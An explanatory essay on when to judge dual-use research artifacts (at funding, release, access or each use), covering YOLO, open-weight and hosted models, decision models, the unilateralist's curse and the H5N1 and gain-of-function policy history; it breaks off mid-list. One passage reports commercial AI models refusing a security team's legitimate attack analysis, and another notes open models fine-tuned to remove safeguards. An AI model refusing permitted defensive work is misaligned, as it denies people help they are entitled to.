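# Late Binding of Permissions: Judging Dual-Use Datasets, Model Weights and Research Results at Release or at Each Use

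## What gets released, and when it can be judged

Late binding of permissions means deciding whether a person may use a research artifact when they want to use it for a particular purpose. The usual alternative is to decide once, before release, for all later users. A research artifact is anything research produces that others can reuse, such as a dataset, a trained model, code, a laboratory protocol or a published result. Many artifacts can be used for harm as well as good, and the people who fund, make, publish and host them control their use through measures such as publication review, application procedures for sensitive data, licences, tests before release and checks on the users of commercial AI models. These measures differ in when someone decides, and therefore in how much that person can know.

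The image-recognition program YOLO shows how much can happen after release. *You Only Look Once* (2015) described how it finds and labels objects in images fast enough to keep up with live video, and demonstrated it on a webcam and on paintings. Its makers put the source code on a public website. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) hoped that most people were using such detectors for things like counting zebras in a national park, but they had begun to worry about other uses. They wrote that much of the field's funding came from the military, and disclosed in a footnote that their own funders included the US Office of Naval Research and Google. Researchers, they wrote, had "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". The blurb for Raw Data's podcast episode *Training Computers to See* (2019) describes Redmon seeing his work put to uses "he'd never envisioned",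 some of which might kill people. In February 2020 he gave up computer-vision research, citing "military applications and privacy concerns", as Synced reported in *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020).

Two months later a different team published *YOLOv4* (2020), which was faster and more accurate than Redmon's last version and could be trained on one ordinary graphics processor. Kot's *Computer Vision for UAV-Based Reconnaissance Under Conditions of Modern Warfare*, a paper from Kyiv Polytechnic, proposes YOLO-type detectors for spotting military vehicles, artillery positions and groups of personnel from drones. Root Nation's magazine profile *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* follows a teenager who gave himself 48 hours to train two drone-vision models with YOLOv8. Another group designed that later version,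 so he was using Redmon's published method more than Redmon's own files. He did not need Redmon's permission, so Redmon could not refuse it. Many people would also approve of what he was doing, which is one reason a single verdict on YOLO in 2015 would have been so hard to get right.

### From program names to permissions

When a computer program contains the instruction "save", something has to connect that name to a particular piece of code. Under early binding, the compiler, the tool that turns source text into a runnable program, makes the connection once, and every later run uses it. Under late binding, the running program looks up the name each time it reaches the instruction, so the same "save" can write to a disk today and to a server tomorrow. Early binding is fast and exposes many mistakes before anyone runs the program. Late binding can handle cases that nobody knew about when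 the program was built, but it requires a lookup on every call, and some failures appear only in use.

Permissions can work either way. The makers of YOLO bound theirs early: they put the code online, and that settled the matter for the zebra counters and the drone builders alike. A hospital that considers each request for its patient records binds late. (The phrase is a loan from programming, with no established use in research ethics or AI governance.)

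The comparison fails in one respect, because a person who holds a copy of an artifact can skip the lookup, which a running program cannot do. Late binding of permissions therefore needs somebody who controls access to the artifact and can refuse a use. A rule about later uses is not enough. In 2024 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), that Chinese researchers had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a language model that Meta had made available for download. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army. Meta's licence expressly forbade military use, as The Decoder noted in *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, but this did not stop the researchers because they already had the model.

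### What counts as dual use

In everyday terms, a dual-use artifact is one that can do harm as well as good. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify military targets or, after adaptation, cancer cells. Beyond that, definitions differ, mostly over whether anyone's intentions matter.

The European Union's export-control regulation covers items that "can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and technology, as well as items useful for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under this wording, an official can classify an item by studying only the item itself.

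*Thorny Roses* (2023) takes the opposite approach. Its authors surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, between April and June 2022. They tested a draft definition of dual use, which covered any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. About 56% agreed with it, but most respondents found it too vague and wanted to know what "task" and "harmful" meant. The revised version defines dual use as the "malicious reuse" of artifacts whose makers meant no harm. This excludes a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes, because nobody intends the harm. It also excludes software for predicting which offenders will reoffend, because the authors regard its primary use as already harmful. They also leave out what they call sanction, meaning harm that those in power regard as justified.

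These two definitions apply differently to a drone that recognises artillery. Its detector has civil and military uses, so it fits the European wording, whatever export law requires. Whether it fits the survey-based definition depends on whether the drone's builders are acting maliciously, and a Ukrainian and a Russian officer would disagree about that.

Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on what researchers intended misses most of the risk, since results move between fields and other people recombine them. That seems right about the maker's intent, which tells us little about what strangers will do later. The criticism doesn't apply to the user's intent, but that doesn't exist until there is a user, so a definition that depends on it cannot sort artifacts before release. It is more practical to define dual use as an artifact's usefulness for both beneficial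 and seriously harmful purposes, and to leave intent to whoever judges a particular use.

### Datasets, weights, code and papers

A later judge's options depend on the kind of artifact, especially whether people can copy it, modify it, or combine it with other things, and whether anyone can recall it.

| Artifact | Copy | Modify | Combine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Easy once it leaves its custodian | Users clean, filter and relabel it | Linking it to other data can reveal new facts about people | Only where the custodian kept the sole copy; models trained on it remain |
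| Open weights | Easy, given storage | Fine-tuning on modest hardware, at least for small models | Users attach adapters, tools and other models | No |
| Hosted model | Users never hold it | Only as the provider allows | Users can feed its outputs into other systems | Yes, the provider can switch it off |
| Code | Easy | Easy for a programmer | Programmers build on it routinely | No, once others have copies |
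| Written result | Easy, and readers remember it | Readers extend and correct it | Any reader can join it to other knowledge | A retraction marks it as unsound but leaves it known |

Models take up two rows because the form of release changes nearly every answer. A trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With open weights, the developer publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and change the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's machines and users send it requests, which the provider can monitor and refuse. Many arrangements fall in between. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into which part of the model to share, what people may do with it (query, inspect, fine-tune or alter it), and which groups may do so.

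Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and it needs far less computing power than training from scratch. One popular method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which people can share separately. In early 2025 the image model Flux had more than 3,000 variants on the sharing platform Hugging Face, almost 1,000 of them tagged as LoRA, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. It also put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The original developer usually doesn't see how others modify or use the released model. But someone who modifies a model with direct access to its weights may be better placed to find and fix the resulting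 risks than someone who fine-tunes it through a provider's interface, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access for this reason, and estimates that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which together cost about $200,000, not counting servers. But a small model derived from DeepSeek's reasoning system runs on a personal computer, so cost limits access to some open models and hardly affects access to others.

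How a release will be combined with others is the hardest property to foresee, because each part may look harmless alone. ZIR System sells a kit that lets strike drones find their own targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, reports that the kit's recognition model was trained on openly available data and that the company is using ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, to work towards full autonomy. Someone reviewing ArduPilot by itself would have seen navigation software.

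The image-sharing site CivitAI tried something close to recall when it banned deepfakes of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 5,000 of the models later turned up on Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual material made without the subject's consent. A platform can withdraw its own listing, but it can't control copies that other people have already saved.

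### Who can judge, and when

Dual-use work can be judged at any of five moments: at funding, at release, at access, at each use, or after harm. Those judging it tend to know more at the later moments, but they also tend to have less control once copies circulate.

At the funding stage, a grant agency or review board knows the aim and the team from the proposal and can easily stop or change the work, but the artifact does not exist yet. Ethics boards at this stage mostly consider harm to study participants. Michael Bernstein and colleagues proposed in 2021 that universities add a board to consider harm to society. A naval research office was among YOLO's funders by 2018, so at least some of the people involved probably knew of possible military interest.

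At release, the decision belongs to the authors, their employer, or a journal or conference. They can examine and test the finished artifact, but they cannot know who will use it. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to ask authors for a section on the broader impact of their work, and Redmon announced in an online discussion of that rule that he had stopped his computer vision research. Researchers do not always use the opportunity to judge their work at release. In the *Thorny Roses* survey, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and nearly a third took no steps against misuse. Those who considered it did so mainly while choosing a topic and while writing up, and less after submission, although *Thorny Roses* notes that harms are often easier to identify once the artifact exists. The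 respondents came almost entirely from Europe and North America, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

A request for access is the first point at which a custodian can judge a particular user. The custodian sees the applicant, their institution and their stated purpose, and can refuse. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a secure data room where more than 100 approved companies train military AI on structured datasets. The detectors these companies start from may be freely available, but the companies must apply for the data that would improve the detectors for combat. Unless the work also happens on the custodian's machines, the custodian has to rely on the applicant's word about how the material will be used. If recipients can take copies away, any one of them can defeat the access controls by leaking a copy, as happened in 2023 with the weights of Meta's first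 LLaMA model.

The provider of a hosted model can see each request, refuse it and close the account, though it may not know who is typing or how the answer will be used. Nobody can do the same for a downloaded model. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor, so only the user can judge each use.

Courts, regulators and platforms know the most after harm has occurred. They can punish, order compensation and remove listings, and they may learn something for the next release. But they cannot undo the harm, and tracing it to a particular artifact may be difficult. Williams-Jones observes that governments often regulate a technology only after it has begun to circulate, and that no single actor oversees the whole process.

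### Safety and legitimacy

A judgment made at any point may be about safety, meaning whether something could cause harm, or about legitimacy, meaning whether the person has the right to do it, given who consented, who owns the material and what the purpose is.

Whether a use is harmful and whether it is legitimate are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because the worst cases fail on both. A harmless use can be illegitimate, as when a researcher reuses patients' records for a sound statistical study that the patients never agreed to. Dangerous uses can also be legitimate. The companies in the Ukrainian data room are building weapons, so they would all fail a test based only on whether their models could hurt anyone, but the ministry is asking whether the applicant is entitled to the data. With deepfakes, the same fine-tuning technique can train an image model to reproduce a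 style of drawing or a real woman's face. Using it on her face without her agreement is objectionable even before anyone is deceived or harassed.

The two questions can also be answered at different times. Developers can test for the dangerous abilities they think of before release. Purpose and entitlement depend on the user, so a judge at release can only guess at them. Consent and ownership in the source material are the exception, because they are settled, properly or not, when someone collects the data. If a company trains a model on photographs it had no right to collect, checking each later user will not supply the missing consent.

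## What is gained and lost by judging later

Judging a use later means having more information but less control. Researchers who study technology and the environment have debated this trade-off since the 1970s.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

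Collingridge described a gradual loss of control, as firms invest in a technology and users come to depend on it. With open weights, control can be lost in an afternoon. Hosted models and guarded datasets fit his description better, because they can still be withdrawn, but doing so becomes expensive once a hospital, for example, has built its systems around one.

Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, to manage entrenchment, and to favour technologies whose mistakes people can notice and correct, a property he called corrigibility. Late binding keeps a decision corrigible as long as the artifact stays with its custodian.

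### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar choice about land, where development is hard to undo and its consequences may become clearer with time. The result also applies to releasing a model, as some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose a laboratory can release a model now or in a year. Releasing it now brings in $10 million in the first year. After that, the model is equally likely to bring in another $60 million or cost $40 million, an average gain of $10 million. Immediate release therefore has an expected value of $20 million. But if the laboratory will learn during the year which outcome to expect, it can wait and release the model only in the good case. Waiting then has an expected value of half of $60 million, or $30 million, so it is better even though immediate release has a positive expected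 value in both periods.

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the extra value of being able to act on new information. Here it is $20 million, because waiting would be worth only $10 million if the laboratory learned nothing. If the first year's benefit were more than $20 million, the laboratory should still release at once. Arrow and Fisher accepted that some irreversible steps are worth taking. The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and, as the OECD points out, an opportunity to learn.

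It is doubtful whether judging research artifacts later gives people an opportunity to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whatever people decide from information that they get only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, which strengthens the case for some drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought that people could usually learn about environmental costs without going ahead, since biologists can study the plants on a piece of land before anyone develops it.

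It seems that some kinds of misuse can be discovered by testing and others only through use. A laboratory can learn something by testing its own model, but locking the model away for a year won't reveal what many outside users will try. Checking each use will reveal this, while the custodian can still stop them. So Arrow and Fisher's result supports late binding rather better than it supports plain delay.

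### A simple model

A custodian can release an artifact openly, withhold it, or check each use. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real artifact.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of uses | 1,000,000 |
| p | Share of uses that are harmful | 10 in 1,000,000 |
| B | Benefit of each benign use | $100 |
| H | Harm from each harmful use | $20 million |
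| s | Share of harmful uses that the check stops | 90% |
| f | Share of benign uses that the check wrongly refuses | 2% |
| c | Cost of checking one use | $1 |

Withholding yields zero. Open release yields the benefit of all the benign uses minus the harm from all the harmful ones:

N[(1 − p)B − pH]

Checked use loses some of the benefit to wrongful refusals, lets through some of the harm, and costs money to run:

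N[(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)H − c]

With the example values, open release loses about $100 million, because ten harmful uses at $20 million each outweigh almost a million benign ones at $100 each. Checking each use gains about $77 million.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that checking is better than open release when psH is greater than (1 − p)fB + c, meaning that the harm the check prevents per use exceeds the benefit it blocks plus its own cost. Here the harm prevented is $180 and the blocked benefit plus cost is about $3, so even a check that caught only 2% of harmful uses would be better than open release. But withholding would be better than checking if the check caught fewer than about 51.5% of harmful uses.

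| Case | Open release | Withholding | Checked use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example values | −$100 million | 0 | $77 million |
| Detection falls to 40% | −$100 million | 0 | −$23 million |
| Harmful users take copies out of the checked system | −$100 million | 0 | −$103 million |
| Harmful users already had copies | −$100 million | −$200 million | −$103 million |
| H is $1 million and f is 10% | $90 million | 0 | $88 million |

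In the two rows about copies, harmful users avoid the check, so it only inconveniences benign users. Whether the custodian should have withheld the artifact depends on where the copies came from. If they leaked from the checked system, withholding would have prevented the harm. If they were already circulating, withholding is the worst choice, because the ten harmful users still use the copies while the benign users get nothing.

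In the last row, each harmful use does less damage and the check refuses more honest people. The check prevents $9 of harm per use and costs $11, so open release is slightly better. This is probably true of most research artifacts, whose worst plausible uses would do far less than $20 million of damage.

### Rare disasters and existing substitutes

H is the hardest value to estimate, and an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful uses cost $1 million each and the other costs $20 billion. The average is about $21 million, close to the figure in the example. But a release that led to ten harmful uses would avoid the disaster 99 times in 100, each time with a net gain of about $90 million. Anyone studying the record of such releases would probably conclude they were safe.

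Checking also helps less when a few users would cause most of the harm. A check with a 90% detection rate catches nine of the ten harmful users, but the one it misses may well be the most skilled. If that person alone would cause half of the $200 million in damage, checking loses about $3 million, and withholding is slightly better.

Substitutes, however, lower H. If a harmful user could do the same damage with another tool, the release did not cause it, so H should include only the marginal risk, the harm that the release adds. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, uses this idea in a test in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let a government block a model's release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard to meet when other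 countries publish similar models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a US government analysis, lists this among the drawbacks of restricting weights.

Substitutes take time to obtain, though, and some people obtain them sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders would each need to replace a withheld AI model, for instance by stealing it or waiting for a foreign release. If the attackers tend to be faster, withholding gives them an advantage over the defenders. This is a real objection to withholding but not a decisive one, because open release also equips opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

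Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% of those where it was highest. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the values. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%. The shares help show which assumptions matter, but they aren't the odds that a policy is right.

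Some evidence indicates how long withholding model weights can delay misuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (cited in Commey). The real delay may be longer, because an attacker still needs time to turn such a model into a working operation.

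### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The simple model values every benign use at $100, but some benign users protect other people from harmful uses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research that could be misused reduces misuse overall. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It most helps those who can use a result but could not have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what the researchers release. Code helps less skilled people, while weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

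For defenders, much depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Publishing a software flaw after warning the maker often improves security, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and people would have had to change locks by hand all over the world. Uranium enrichment is a worse case still, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

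Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is hard to patch, more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from identifying each other by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, though they accept that its benefits outside security may still outweigh this harm.

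Researchers often reason that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject this argument, because every group could use it to excuse itself by pointing to the others. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should adopt. That seems right for researchers who share norms and could coordinate, but it has less force when an equivalent result already exists or will be produced by people such a norm wouldn't influence.

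Checks can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Commey recounts that the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. In the simple model each of those refusals would cost $100. The rate of wrongful refusal may be low on average but high among people whose work looks most like an attack.

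### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has assumed a single custodian, but often several laboratories have the same result, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful releases more likely even if everyone means well. Each laboratory estimates the value of publishing with some error. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic laboratory determines whether the result is published, and its estimate is likely to be too high.

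If publication would do one unit of harm, and each laboratory's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit, a single laboratory wrongly favours publication about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory does so is about half with four laboratories and 82% with ten. Conversely, if any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, so a review system that gives many people a veto will refuse too many projects.

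Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their information, demand a higher estimated benefit before going ahead, or accept a majority vote.

One reply is that sensible people would do some of this unprompted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers researchers deciding whether to write a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else would write the paper, in which case the others have probably judged it harmful, and the researcher has reason to doubt their own view. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, nobody could infer anyone's judgment from their silence. The post finds a stable outcome in which each researcher who favours the paper writes it only some of the time.

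If 15 researchers are each right 75% of the time, each one who judges a paper good should write it only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that someone writes a harmful paper is then about 43%, compared with 99% if they all follow their own judgment. The chance that nobody writes a good paper is about 18%. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so careful private reasoning is a poor replacement for talking to the others.

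*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, objects that lone dissenters have done more good than harm and that people are already too inclined to conform. Bostrom and colleagues accept much of this history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. But they say that acting alone may have been valuable when other pressures held people back too strongly, and that those pressures are weaker in modern science, which rewards being first. The historical argument is hard to settle because neither side offers a count of cases, and it matters less for a release that nobody can undo.

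Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch them and the testers can still stop the drug. He would worry about the curse mainly in cases of rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights has no such later stage. Hosting the model restores one, but if several companies host similar models, a user refused by one can try the next, so the most permissive company determines what users can do.

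## Pathogen research: deciding whether to publish

Biologists have argued since 2001 about whether particular results are too dangerous to publish. At first the decision fell to journal editors, who could accept or reject a finished manuscript. The US government has since moved the main decision earlier, to when a scientist applies for funding for the experiment, which is the opposite of late binding. One reason is that an attempt in 2011 and 2012 to show two influenza papers in full to only some readers failed.

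### What editors could do

In early 2001 an Australian team trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that it had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed many mice vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics asked why a journal had published the work. The anthrax letters posted in the United States that autumn made the question political. In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals issued a joint statement. They accepted that editors would occasionally judge a paper's potential harm to be greater than its benefit, and that such a paper should be changed or not published. They also held that papers need enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, which is usually the same detail that someone seeking to misuse it would want.

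The statement left the decision to editors, who have the text and the opinions of a few referees but no intelligence about who might misuse a result. They also have no say over a manuscript that its authors take elsewhere. In 2005, *Science was* about to print a paper on the reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. US health officials asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review it first. The board, a group of outside experts who could advise but not forbid, unanimously favoured publication.

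The horsepox paper of 2018 did not go through such a panel. A Canadian team had used DNA ordered by post to build the virus, a relative of smallpox that nobody had found in nature for decades. A company had paid for much of the work, so US rules for federal grants did not apply. *Science* rejected the paper, partly because of the burden of reviewing it for dual-use risks, and *PLOS ONE* published it after its own committee approved it. The work was already public by then, since the lead scientist had described it to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and reporters had covered it in 2017. Authors can try several journals and need only one to accept, which is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse.

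### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. That year two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for its opinion.

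In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Only people with a legitimate need, such as public-health laboratories that watch for dangerous strains, would get the full versions. The journals were prepared to wait, but *Science* made its response to the recommendation depend on a written government plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January, 39 influenza researchers suspended experiments of this kind. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

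The plan for giving vetted readers the details never appeared. In February the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, mostly influenza researchers and public-health officials. They concluded that nobody could build such a scheme in the time available, because it was unclear who would hold the details, who would qualify to see them and on what conditions. They preferred full publication after a delay. American law was a further obstacle. Research meant for open publication is largely exempt from US export controls, but a paper held back could lose the exemption. Sending it to a laboratory in Vietnam might then require a licence. Anyone could also file a freedom-of-information request for a copy held by a government office.

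Restricting access also posed a problem of legitimacy. Countries with H5N1 in their poultry, including Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, had the most to gain from knowing which mutations to look for. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian virus, and Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 in a dispute over who benefited from them. If the US government had decided which Indonesians could read the results, the world might have lost access to more samples, whether or not the restriction improved security.

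The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, described the meeting in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Redaction was no longer an option, so the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. Francis Collins, who ran NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication. The board voted unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, subject to some clarifications. Imperiale found the public-health case compelling but worried afterwards that something bad might happen.

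Some of the facts had changed since December. Fouchier had explained that ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to the impression left by early reports, and officials presented new evidence that knowing the mutations would help surveillance. But the options had changed too, and it is hard to tell whether the new facts or the new options mattered more. Michael Osterholm, another member, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome. Even if he was wrong, the agency that had paid for the experiments was also helping to judge their release, which was a weakness in the arrangement.

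Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical information. Undark reports that a foreign government considered one of the drafts the board read so sensitive that nobody could post it or attach it to an email. Fouchier objected that the licence requirement was censorship of basic research, but he applied and received the licence in April 2012. His employer challenged the requirement in court on principle. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving unsettled whether a scientist must ask permission to submit a paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

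The licence had legal force, which the advisory board lacked. It was still a judgment at release, because once the Dutch authorities had agreed that the paper could go to a journal with readers worldwide, they had no say over who read it.

### Can redaction work?

Nobody tried redaction in this episode, so it is more limited evidence that redaction does not work than is often assumed. Officials had about three months to create an international institution while the journals waited, and the central fact was already public because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

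More time and better administration would not have fixed one weakness in the plan. Once expert laboratories learn that a virus can acquire a certain ability, they know it is worth searching for a way to produce it. Leaving out the methods therefore slows the most capable readers least. Redaction may still be useful because it does more to slow readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who need the instructions. The methods also become harder to keep secret as the number of legitimate readers grows. Surveillance needs many laboratories in many countries, and any of them could leak its copy.

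Withholding data was easier in a 2013 case. A laboratory in California described what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and withheld the gene sequence because no existing antitoxin was thought to work against the toxin. Later tests showed that one did. The laboratory could publish the rest of the paper without the sequence, few people needed the sequence urgently, and secrecy would clearly serve no purpose once there was a working antitoxin. There was no such obvious point at which to release the H5N1 details. Proposals for tiered access to biological data revive the idea of vetted readers, but for data that a custodian can put behind a login before anyone has seen it.

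No one is publicly known to have misused either H5N1 paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because the feared disaster would be rare.

### Why the judgment moved to the grant

The simplest argument for judging earlier is that publication review cannot stop a virus from escaping. This argument gained force in the summer of 2014, when a US government agency potentially exposed dozens of its laboratory workers to anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in an NIH storage room, and news broke that the agency involved in the anthrax incident had also accidentally shipped a dangerous influenza virus. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had just co-written a paper that used records of laboratory infections to argue that experiments like those on H5N1 carried a small but real risk of starting a pandemic.

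Lipsitch also doubted the benefits. According to Undark, a drug-resistant influenza virus that had spread around the world a few years earlier carried a mutation that virologists already knew from the laboratory. The mutation had crippled the strain they studied but was an advantage in a later one. If a mutation's effect depends so much on the rest of the virus, a list of dangerous mutations from one laboratory strain may mislead the people who use it for surveillance. Kawaoka replied that his work had already been useful, for instance by showing that countries should stockpile bird-flu vaccine, and other virologists said that Lipsitch had misread the infection data.

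Review before the work begins also gives more control than review at publication. By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, the researchers, their colleagues and the referees already know the result, and perhaps a conference audience does too. A funder can ask for a different experiment at the proposal stage, when changing the plan is still easy, whereas suppressing a finished paper wastes the work and punishes people who followed the rules. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying experiments, and that NIH has historically funded those in the United States, so one agency's decision could affect most of the American work.

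A proposal describes only what the scientists expect to find. The mousepox team was not trying to defeat a vaccine, and a reviewer reading its plans would have seen a pest-control project. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, said in 2014 that nobody can tell where the next good result will come from. This applies equally to harmful results.

### US policy from 2012 to 2025

The first federal policy on dual-use research in the life sciences appeared on 29 March 2012, the day the advisory board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It covered 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Each later policy changed what triggered a review, who carried it out, or both.

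| Policy | What triggered it | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | Funding agencies, for current and proposed projects |
| September 2014 | The same list | Universities first, then the funding agency |
| October 2014 | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The White House, which paused new funding |
| December 2017 | Work expected to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | A committee in the health department, before funding |
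| May 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens with pandemic potential | Universities, then the funding agency or its department |
| July 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious | Researchers and universities, then a new independent board that advises the funder |

By January 2023, the review system set up in 2017 had identified only three proposed lines of research, all on influenza, as risky enough for extra scrutiny (WFDD 2023). The advisory board proposed widening the system. It had also discussed computer programs that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The 2024 policy adopted some of the board's advice, and people on both sides of the argument responded favorably. Lipsitch supported it, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins who often warns against overregulation,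 told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic".

The 2024 policy was never tried. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had drawn up procedures for it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and, in the meantime, a halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work (*Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). It later paused 40 existing projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The replacement policy came more than fourteen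 months after the order.

### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July and came out on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, defined by a test with two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

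1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
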